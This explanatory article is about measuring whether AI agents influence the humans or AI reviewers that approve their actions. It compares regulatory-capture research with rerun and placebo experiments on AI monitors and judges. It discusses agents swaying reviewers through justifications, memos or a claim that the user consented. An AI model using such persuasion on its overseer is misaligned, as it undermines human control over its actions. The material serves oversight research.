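# Controlled experiments for detecting AI influence over human and AI overseers

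## What counts as AI influence over an overseer, and why is it hard to prove?

An overseer, either a person or a second AI system, reviews much of the work that AI systems do before it takes effect, and approves, scores or blocks it. The system under review often supplies much of what the overseer reads, including explanations of its own conduct, so it may be able to influence the decision. Researchers test for this influence with controlled experiments in which they change what the overseer sees and check whether the decision changes too. Influence over overseers is a problem older than AI. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have argued for decades about regulatory capture, the consistent diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry, and they have rarely been able to prove a case of it.

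Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models. A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then usually draws one at random using those probabilities. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let its output run commands, edit files or send data. A model that does the reviewing is an AI overseer, also called a judge, evaluator or monitor in papers.

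OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, and must request permission to do anything outside it. Since April 2026, users have been able to have a second model review those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 went to the reviewer and 713 were approved. According to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Suppose one of the 713 approved requests was to upload a file to an outside server, and the agent had just written in a visible update that the user had already agreed to this. The question is whether that statement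 caused the reviewer to approve the upload.

The approval rate doesn't show whether an AI influenced its reviewer. A rate of 99% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, or that the reviewer believed anything it read. Even approval of a plainly bad request is weak evidence of influence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. Anthropic attributes this to a habit of clicking "approve", which requires no persuasion from the agent.

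Influence has to mean the difference between what an overseer decides with an AI's input and what the overseer would have decided without that input or with different input. A favourable or mistaken decision does not by itself count as influence.

### What a claim of capture has to show

In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese says most conceptions of capture have three components: industry influences policymakers, it does so to gain private benefits, and the public interest suffers. Coglianese thinks each is hard to demonstrate.

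Influence is hard to prove because, unlike lobbying, it can't be observed directly. Anyone can see a lobbyist enter a ministry, but finding influence requires estimating what the regulator would have done if the lobbyist had stayed away, which nobody has observed. Similarly, the transcript shows the agent's remark about the user's consent but not the remark's effect.

The private benefit is also hard to pin down because it depends on the baseline. If an industry talks a regulator down from a rule costing tens of billions of dollars to one costing a few billion, it has gained compared with the stricter rule but lost compared with no rule. Harm to the public does not follow from either of the other two. A regulator may lean towards rules whose costs far exceed their benefits, and industry pressure may only correct that bias. An AI agent can likewise correct an overseer by truthfully explaining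 why an alarming command is safe, so deciding when influence is undue requires separate criteria.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter test. It defines capture as a consistent or repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, brought about by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that regulation shifted away from it, and show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Much of the older literature doesn't meet this standard. For example, scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out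 that Olney's prediction is not direct evidence of what the Commission did.

Requiring intent works poorly for AI because it is often unclear what it would mean for a model to intend anything. The definition of influence above does not require intent. If the sentence about consent changed the decision, it counts as influence whether the agent was scheming or had misread the user.

Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Capture is weak when special interests reduce a regulation's benefits but still leave the public better off than without it. It is strong when the public would be better served by having no regulation, or by replacing both the rule and the agency. Capture of either strength can also differ in direction. Early theorists worried about firms that used regulation to keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms instead make rules or their enforcement weaker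 than legislators intended or than would serve the public interest. An AI overseer that gradually lets more through than its instructions allow would resemble the corrosive kind.

The book's conclusion puts the line between weak and strong into a formula. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, write B for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs and C for the loss due to capture. A regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff η, which is zero or more. Capture is strong when

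B − K − C < η,

or, put differently, when C exceeds B − (η + K).

Suppose η is 10 and a drug-safety rule has benefits of 200 and costs of 50. Capture is then strong only if it destroys more than 140 of the benefits. If industry pressure destroys 90, nearly half the benefits, a net 60 remains, so the capture is widespread but still weak. If a second rule has benefits of 70 and costs of 50, a loss of only 15 leaves a net 5, which is below the cutoff, so even a modest amount of capture is strong. The same arithmetic fits an AI overseer if B is the harm that its reviews prevent and K is the expense and delay they cause, so an overseer that agents often sway may still be worth keeping.

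Moss and Carpenter introduce the formula by assuming that B, K and C can all be observed. C is hard to observe because it is the difference between what the regulation delivers and what it would have delivered without the capture. It can't be inferred from poor results either, since, as Carpenter warns in an essay for ProMarket, a regulation whose costs exceed its benefits may be unwise without anyone having captured it. An analyst can therefore use the welfare condition only if someone has already measured the influence.

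### Two decisions, only one of them observed

Let D(1) be the overseer's decision when it sees the AI's input and D(0) its decision when it does not. Each decision is coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The influence of the input on that decision is D(1) − D(0). Both potential outcomes are well defined beforehand, but only one ever occurs, so the difference between them cannot be observed. Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin.

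In the Codex example, the reviewer saw the sentence and approved, so D(1) = 1, but the record is consistent with either value of D(0). If D(0) is also 1, the reviewer would have approved anyway and the sentence had no influence. If D(0) is 0, the sentence caused the approval.

Holland stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, so a claim that an AI influenced its overseer is incomplete without a stated alternative. "Without the sentence" could mean that the agent wrote nothing, that it wrote something bland, or that a different model wrote the update. Each of these defines its own D(0), so the effect can depend on which one is used.

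Comparing many decisions made with the input against many made without it gives a misleading result when the two groups differ in some other way that also affects the decision, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 800 of them routine and 200 risky. The overseer approves every routine request, with or without a justification. It approves 50% of risky requests that have no justification and 70% of those that have one. The agent justifies 80 routine requests and 180 risky ones, so the overseer approves 206 of the 260 justified requests (79%) and 730 of the 740 others (99%). Justifications raise the approval rate for risky requests by 20 points and have no effect on routine ones, but in this comparison they appear to lower approval by about 19 points because the agent writes most of them for risky requests, which are approved less often.

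The comparison fails because the justified requests were weaker to begin with. Without the justifications, the overseer would have approved only 65% of them, 33 points below the approval rate for the bare requests. The justifications raised approval by 14 points, which left the raw gap of −19 points.

Researchers who study regulation face the same difficulty, and they can't see the underlying numbers. Several generations of research have found that agencies' decisions match what industry wants. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, points out that few of these studies could rule out other reasons for the match, such as industry and the public actually wanting the same thing. Moss and Carpenter cite the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which was long treated as a textbook case of capture by established stations. Every major interest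 group, including listeners, had supported the refusal.

Randomisation deals with confounding. The agent writes a justification for every request, and a coin toss decides whether the overseer sees it. The two groups then have about the same mix of risky and routine requests, and of anything else that might matter, including things the experimenter never thought of. In the example, the overseer would approve about 94% of the requests with a visible justification and 90% of the others. The 4-point difference is the true average effect over all 1,000 requests.

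But it is an average, and Holland notes that when effects vary a lot from case to case, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one case that somebody cares about. Out of every 100 risky requests, the overseer approves 70 with a justification and 50 without. Perhaps the justifications only turned 20 refusals into approvals. Or perhaps they turned all 50 refusals into approvals and 30 approvals into refusals, because some of them made the overseer suspicious. Both explanations fit the same 70 and 50, but the justification was responsible for 20 of the 70 approvals (29%) on the first and 50 of them (71%) on the second. Collecting more requests would not narrow that range, because both explanations would still fit the data. This is called an identification problem.

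### Running the overseer again

Holland calls randomisation the statistical solution. The "scientific" solution is to test the same unit twice, as when someone flicks a switch off and on to see whether it controls a lamp. This works if the unit responds the same way whenever it is tested (temporal stability) and the first test doesn't change its response to the second (causal transience), which are assumptions that lamps usually satisfy.

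A human reviewer who has read the agent's argument cannot unread it, and will remember having ruled on the request before. Reviewing also changes how people judge later requests, even when no request is repeated. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The company's AI reviewer blocked the same share however long the session had run.

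An AI overseer is much more like the lamp. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they carry nothing over from one run to the next apart from the text they receive. An investigator can therefore take the recorded transcript from the Codex example, delete the sentence about consent and submit the rest to the same model, which has no memory of having approved the request. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses this property to produce artificial data sets that show both potential outcomes, which no data set about people can do.

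Developers already make comparisons of this sort. The AI reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this is to stop the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic had earlier tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, and the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions. This result fits both the idea that the prose swayed the reviewer and Anthropic's other suggestion, that a shorter transcript is easier to read. Because Anthropic added the messages and tool output together, the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Even when an overseer can be rerun, experimenters need to change one thing at a time to identify the cause.

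The random draw adds a further complication. Suppose the investigator submits the original transcript 100 times and the edited one 100 times, and gets 70 and 50 approvals respectively. This shows that the sentence raised the chance of approval for this particular request by roughly 20 points, which is more than anyone could learn about a human official. It still does not settle whether the sentence caused the approval that actually happened. Because each run makes a new random draw, the probability that it did could again be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

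Chatzi and colleagues close this gap by replaying the randomness too. Their sampler gives every candidate token a random number, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = argmax over t of (log Dₜ + Uₜ),

where Dₜ is the probability of token t and Uₜ the random number, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. If one saves the state of the random number generator, one can later change the text, let the model compute new probabilities and reuse the old random numbers. The result is what this model, with this luck, would have written. The method has a property called counterfactual stability: the original token is replaced only if its probability has dropped relative to that of a rival. For a one-word verdict, this means that deleting the sentence can turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse, which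 picks out the lower figure, 29%. A different sampler could produce the same probabilities and a different counterfactual. The answer is a fact about the machine only if the machine really used that sampler when it made the decision. Otherwise it is an assumption.

Hardware also makes influence harder to prove. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling switched off. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences to the number and version of the graphics chips and to how many requests the server handles at once. In models that reason at length, tiny rounding errors early in an answer can change the reasoning that follows. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes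 serving software that gives repeatable output, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This works even with random sampling on, if the user fixes the seed. Without such software, an investigator needs placebo runs, in which nothing relevant changes, to learn how often the verdict changes by itself.

The investigator also needs the full transcript and access to the same version of the model. OpenAI's software keeps review transcripts by default. Its reviewer rarely looks things up on the user's computer before deciding, but when it does, the investigator would also have to restore the files to their state at the time of the review.

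Money can remove most of these obstacles, which are matters of engineering and record-keeping, but it can't return a human official to the moment before they read a memo. Research on people therefore has to compare groups, assigned at random where possible, and it yields average effects. Even such comparisons are hard to make in the study of regulation. Carpenter and Moss judged in 2014 that causal inference of the kind a randomised experiment allows was "most often impossible" there, though field experiments on regulators do exist.

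## What have experiments on human regulators been able to show?

Experiments have shown that pollution auditors report more honestly when the plants they inspect no longer choose and pay them, and that congressional offices give better access to people they know are campaign donors. Scholars of regulatory capture have usually had to rely on much weaker evidence.

### Where correlation misled

Moss and Carpenter review two well-known cases in which a decision that suited an industry looked like proof of capture until someone examined the record more closely.

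The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band had support well beyond the established stations. Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the economist Thomas Hazlett, who presented the refusal as capture, relied heavily on a single source, *Radio Broadcast*. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined a wider record and found that radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose more spectrum to commercial stations. The broadcasters themselves were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of a wider band. If the stations had said nothing, the commission would still have heard objections from almost everyone else, so it would probably have refused anyway.

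The Minerals Management Service is a harder case because some of its officials did take bribes and excessive gifts. The agency policed offshore drilling in the United States and collected revenue from the companies it policed. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), the Interior Department broke up the agency a month later, and the department's secretary blamed the agency's conflicting missions. Christopher Carrigan, a contributor to Moss and Carpenter's volume, nevertheless doubts that capture explains the agency's policy. Voters and elected legislators wanted more drilling, and the agency had broad public support when it rushed to open 5.8 million previously closed acres of the Gulf.

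The bribes show that some officials were corrupt, but not that the agency would have regulated differently without the bribes. Public support may be enough to explain the policy, as in Carrigan's account, but that does not show that the industry had no influence. Breaking up the agency could not show whether the industry had influenced policy, because the government reorganised the whole agency at once and left no unreformed part for comparison.

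### The Gujarat pollution audits

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured emissions on three visits a year and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor who reported a violation therefore risked losing a customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test what would happen without that risk.

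They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for two years. The other 240, the control group, went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said. Control plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than proper sampling would usually have cost.
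- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay or reach the regulator. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with independent measurements of the same chimney or outlet.

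Under the old system the reports were badly wrong. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat readings, only 19% of plants fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The repeat readings were needed because the clustering in the auditors' reports was weak evidence of misreporting by itself. Plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or a captured regulator might have set the limit where they could narrowly meet it. The repeat readings count against both explanations, since under either one they would have clustered below the limit too.

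Across all pollutants, 56% of measurements in the control group were within the limit according to the repeat readings, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%, to roughly 5 points. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, which could distort the comparison if those plants differed from the rest. When the researchers reweighted the data to account for this, the cut was 19 points.

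Part of the original gap may not have come from dishonesty, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters just for that day, whereas the repeat visits were unannounced. But plants in the new system also knew their audit dates, so one-day clean-ups do not easily explain why the gap shrank there.

The same audit firms reported differently under the new system, so its effect was not simply a matter of attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that its reports showed compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. This is the closest the trial came to testing the same overseer twice, but the plants were different and a firm could send different teams. In a stricter comparison, the researchers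 subtracted the repeat readings to remove any real difference in pollution. This comparison used far fewer readings, and its effect was in the same direction but could plausibly have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

The researchers also found tentative evidence that once the colleges began checking control plants, audit firms with a recently checked client reported more accurately at other control plants. The firms had apparently realised that someone might check those plants too. Measuring human overseers may therefore change the behaviour under study.

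The plants cut pollution in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, because a few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator mostly reserved closure warnings and power cuts for plants many times over the limit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the board extended the reform across the state, with software that assigns auditors at random so that neither plants nor officials can choose them.

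The trial shows that the whole package made auditors more truthful, but not which parts were responsible. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, which suggests that the pay mattered. But every auditor in the new system began receiving accuracy pay at the same time, so randomisation does not rule out other causes of the rise. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts make little sense alone. For instance, a flat fee does not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor.

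The result was so clear because pollution can be measured again. A second reading from the same chimney let the researchers show that auditors had been reporting falsely, and not merely that the two groups of auditors disagreed. Most regulatory decisions, such as whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, can't be checked by repeating a measurement.

### Donors and access to Congress

The influence of campaign donations is similarly hard to prove. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet their allies, so donors could get more meetings even if the money made no difference. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by randomising what the politicians' offices knew.

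In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the CREDO members who would attend had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 offices, chosen at random, called the attendees "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". CREDO's staff followed up with scripted replies so that they would treat both groups of offices the same way.

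Eight of the 64 offices (12.5%) that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although with so few meetings its true size is uncertain. Offices that knew were only slightly more likely to grant a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), a difference that could easily be chance, so knowing about the donations mainly changed how senior a person the visitors met.

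This is evidence about access, which may or may not lead to influence over policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Kalla and Broockman say this is too few to tell whether access changed anything. They also can't say why the word "donors" increased access. Offices may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors were better informed or more committed to the issue.

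The effect may not extend to other officials either. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a field experiment with public records requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors got better access. The law requires officials to answer such requests but does not require a chief of staff to grant a meeting, so there may have been less room for favouritism.

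### Patent examiners and their future employers

Some pressures are almost impossible to assign at random, such as the hope of a better-paid job with a firm one regulates, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which ordinary administration produces something close to random assignment. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found one at the United States Patent and Trademark Office, which sends each application to a specialised group of examiners and allocates it within the group more or less at random. Many examiners later leave for the law firms that file the applications.

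Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million decisions to the examiners' later careers. Examiners approved applications from firms that later hired them more often than other applications, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The overall approval rate was 63%. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions with that same examiner's other decisions, and adjusting for the fact that some firms generally get better results.

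Because the office allocates the applications, lenient examiners can't simply have picked the easy ones. But chance did not decide which examiner would join which firm. An examiner might approve a firm's applications and later work there because the firm is good, with no favour involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for patterns that job-seeking would produce and admiration for one firm would not:

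- Examiners were also more lenient, by about 5 points in the strictest comparison, towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. These were firms where they might have hoped to work.
- The leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left for private practice favoured firms near the colleges they had attended, a tie that existed before they handled any applications. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

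The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a rough sign that the examiners had accepted weaker applications. Together, these findings make an innocent explanation hard to defend. But they don't come from a randomised trial, and examiners who leave may differ from those who stay in ways the data don't record.

The finding also doesn't hold for every agency. Earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find capture, and law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hire its harsher prosecutors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes research whose conclusions differ by agency.

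### What the researchers could and could not vary

In these studies, the following things varied at random or nearly so:

- who chose and paid the auditor, how much the auditor earned, and whether anyone checked the readings (in Gujarat, all as one package);
- whether a congressional office knew that its visitors were donors, but not whether the visitors got access, which was the outcome;
- which examiner handled a patent application, but not which firm would later offer that examiner a job.

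A larger trial in Gujarat could have separated the parts of the package. No increase in size would have allowed the researchers to do any of the following:

- have the same official decide the same case twice, once under the pressure and once without it (each office received one version of the email, and each application went to one examiner);
- put the same case before the same official again with a different company or industry behind it, and everything else unchanged;
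- remove the official's memory of the case, of past dealings with the company, or of having been checked before.

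## What does rerunning a decision with a different model show?

Rerunning an AI overseer's decision with a different model's input shows whether the overseer approves more often with one input than with the other. Unlike Gujarat's auditors or a congressional office, the overseer can decide the same case from scratch dozens of times. But the result depends on the comparison model, and it doesn't show which feature of the input caused the difference.

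### The protocol, with an invented example

Suppose a company has an AI overseer review changes to its software. Model A writes a change and a one-page memo arguing that the change is safe, and the overseer approves it. To find out whether the memo influenced the approval, an investigator would take these steps:

1. Record the case. The record must hold everything the overseer read, its instructions, settings and model version, and the state of any files it could open.
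2. Restore the situation as it stood just before the memo arrived.
3. Insert a memo by model B about the same change. Model B gets the same information that model A had.
4. Let the same overseer decide, many times over, from that starting point. Do the same with model A's original memo.
5. Compare the two approval rates.

The code under review stays the same. If model B also wrote the code, a fall in approvals might only mean that its code was worse. The overseer stays the same too, because replacing it would test something else, such as whether models judge other models from their own family more leniently.

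Say the overseer approves in 34 of 50 reruns with model A's memo (68%) and in 22 of 50 with model B's (44%). The gap is 24 points, and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 5 to 43 points. So model A's memo very probably made approval more likely than model B's did, but the effect could be slight or huge. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 700 reruns with each memo, which is feasible with an AI overseer.

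More reruns would not make this a finding about the two models, because each model would write a somewhat different memo every time and the investigator has tested only one from each. The investigator would need many memos from both models to support a claim about the models, and would also need many cases to support a claim about how easily the overseer is swayed in general.

The choice of cases also affects the result, because a change that the overseer would approve whatever the memo said can't show any influence. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, dealt with this by selecting close calls. They didn't swap models, but they used the same basic design, in which one AI decider judges the same request repeatedly with one input changed. From 310 invented requests under nine real policies on matters such as refunds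 and warranties, they kept the 65 that the decider approved in some but not all of four trial decisions. The decider approved one of these, a refund request for a computer game, in none of six tries when the prompt included three similar past cases marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. Across the 65 requests, changing the labels from denied to approved raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points, with an interval of 31 to 52. The effect on an ordinary caseload would probably be smaller, because most requests are not close calls.

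### Why placebo runs come first

In the invented example, the overseer refused in 16 of the 50 reruns with model A's memo, or about a third of the time. An investigator who tried model B's memo just once and got a refusal therefore could not conclude from that alone that model A's memo had secured the approval.

The reruns with the original memo are the placebo runs, which *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) calls null interventions. At a 68% approval rate, two batches of 50 placebo runs would usually differ by less than 18 points by chance. The 24-point gap is larger than that, but chance could easily have produced a 12-point gap.

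An investigator can't use one overseer's noise estimate for another, because the amount of noise varies too much. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and random sampling switched off. The most stable judge contradicted itself in 0.13% of pairs of reruns on one benchmark, while the least stable did so in 5–10% across benchmarks. Averages also hide how unstable some comparisons are. The study's main judge contradicted itself about 5% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. With sampling switched on, the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, and one of them reached 56% on a single question.

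Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns per judge. Five is reasonable for a leaderboard, which averages over hundreds of comparisons, but far too few to settle one disputed approval. With five reruns of each memo, the rates in the invented example would produce about three approvals against two.

Placebo runs can also reveal a faulty restoration if the investigator compares them with the original run and not just with one another. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the AI agent with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. The five copies they restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed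 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies agreed because they all contained the same mistake: the saved states had left out the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position as well, all 24 states matched.

The investigator therefore needs to check restored runs against live ones. One live decision is not enough to establish an approval rate, so the investigator should run some test cases repeatedly, both live and restored, and confirm that the rates match. Individual runs don't have to repeat exactly, and on a hosted model they may not. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could compare four repeated calls to a hosted model, and none matched, whereas a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

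Stable placebo runs are not evidence of good judgement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always prefers the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible. An overseer that approves every memo would also produce perfectly stable placebo runs.

### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes what is probably the most careful rerun protocol so far. The protocol tests whether one AI model can correct another's mistakes by measuring how a supervisor's correction affects an agent's success. It does not measure the agent's influence over the supervisor, although most of the protocol would work for that too.

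The agents, called workers, do back-office jobs for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries or handling product recalls. A program checks whether the final refunds, cancellations, stock changes and emails are exactly right, so no AI judge takes part in the scoring. When a run has failed, another model picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The software then rebuilds the situation just before that step by carrying out every recorded action again from the start, and checks that every response from the simulated systems matches the record byte for byte. It inserts the new action, and the same worker carries on alone. The software does this five times, then another five times with the worker's original action as a placebo. The score is

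causal repair = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where k is 5, Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, t is the chosen step, a′ the replacement action and aₜ the original one.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the worker had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, and the worker then succeeded in all five continuations. It succeeded in only one of five with the original email, so these corrections each scored +80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The worker then failed all five times, but it had succeeded in three of the five placebo runs from that step, so this correction scored −60. Without the placebo runs, the correction would have looked useless rather than harmful.

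Canale and Soulis also removed runs whose outcome was unstable. They started with 143 candidate runs and replayed each one five times from the point where the worker was first about to do something irreversible, using the worker's own action. They kept failed runs if at most 20% of the replays succeeded, and successful runs if at least 80% did. That left 103 runs, 62 failures and 41 successes. Only 3.5% of the replays of the retained failures succeeded. When the researchers restarted the same failures at random steps, again with the worker's own actions, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. After subtracting a placebo at the same step, the score was −0.6, close to zero. The chance of a spontaneous recovery evidently depends on where the run restarts, so a placebo from a different step would have given the wrong baseline.

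Thirteen models diagnosed the 62 failures after the fact. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The evidence that the corrections worked is much stronger, since even the lowest score had an interval well above zero.

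In a second test, five models supervised runs live. Each saw 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success, without knowing which were which. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor could let the worker proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run, and each intervention deducted 5 points. Net scores ranged from +18.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to +29.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored +27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol had been among the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards. On the same 62 failures, its corrections added 45.2 points when made afterwards and 30.6 when made live. It tended to step in early and make the worker read another document, after which the worker could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no detectable gap between the two, so it is unclear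 how often a model that explains failures well will supervise less well.

Canale and Soulis also checked whether the supervisors were responding to the run itself or to the model behind it. Three weaker workers produced all the failures, while a stronger one, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced 18 of the 25 successes. Nobody told the supervisors which worker they were watching, but a supervisor that recognised the weaker workers' style could have scored well simply by distrusting them. Such a supervisor would also interrupt those workers' successful runs, so the researchers added six more of these. Supervisors intervened in 5 of 59 reviews of the weaker workers' successes (8%) and in 16 of 90 reviews of Qwen's (18%), the opposite of what distrust would produce. The supervisors' ranking also stayed the same without Qwen's runs.

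This is good evidence against that one shortcut. It doesn't show that authorship had no effect, because the two groups of runs differed in more than their authors. Canale and Soulis note that they did not test equal numbers of failures and successes from each worker. A stricter test would show supervisors the same run under different apparent authors.

### Turning the protocol round

To measure influence over an overseer, an investigator would restore the overseer's situation instead of the worker's, and replace the agent's memo instead of its action. The outcome would be the overseer's decision, D, which is again 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

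influence = (1/k) Σ Dⱼ(memo A) − (1/k) Σ Dⱼ(memo B).

The overseer originally read Model A's memo, so that memo serves as the placebo. The same byte-for-byte check works here, and it is simpler if the overseer only reads text and opens no files.

Five reruns per memo would be enough to estimate an average over many cases. Canale and Soulis found that using four continuations instead of five changed a model's score by only 0.8 points on average, and that the number of failures limited their precision much more. An investigator examining a single disputed decision has no other cases to average over and needs dozens or hundreds of reruns.

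ReplayRCA's calibration rule should not carry over to experiments on influence. The decision in the invented example has a 68% approval rate, which falls between the rule's 20% and 80% cutoffs, so the rule would discard it. Unstable runs make it harder to test whether a correction rescued a failing agent, but an experiment on influence should keep them because they are the decisions a memo can most easily change.

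### What differs between two models' memos

If the 24-point gap is real, model A's memo may have reported a test result that model B's left out, organised the same facts better, or simply sounded more confident. In the first case, the overseer was right to approve more often. Swapping models changes content, quality and style together, so the approval rates can't separate their effects.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran into this problem in a large model swap. They had four models write arguments for both sides of 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed. Then 20 configurations of AI judge decided the cases, each time reading opposing arguments by two different models. The models were assigned sides at random, so each should have won half the time if the judges had responded only to the merits of the case.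 Instead, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

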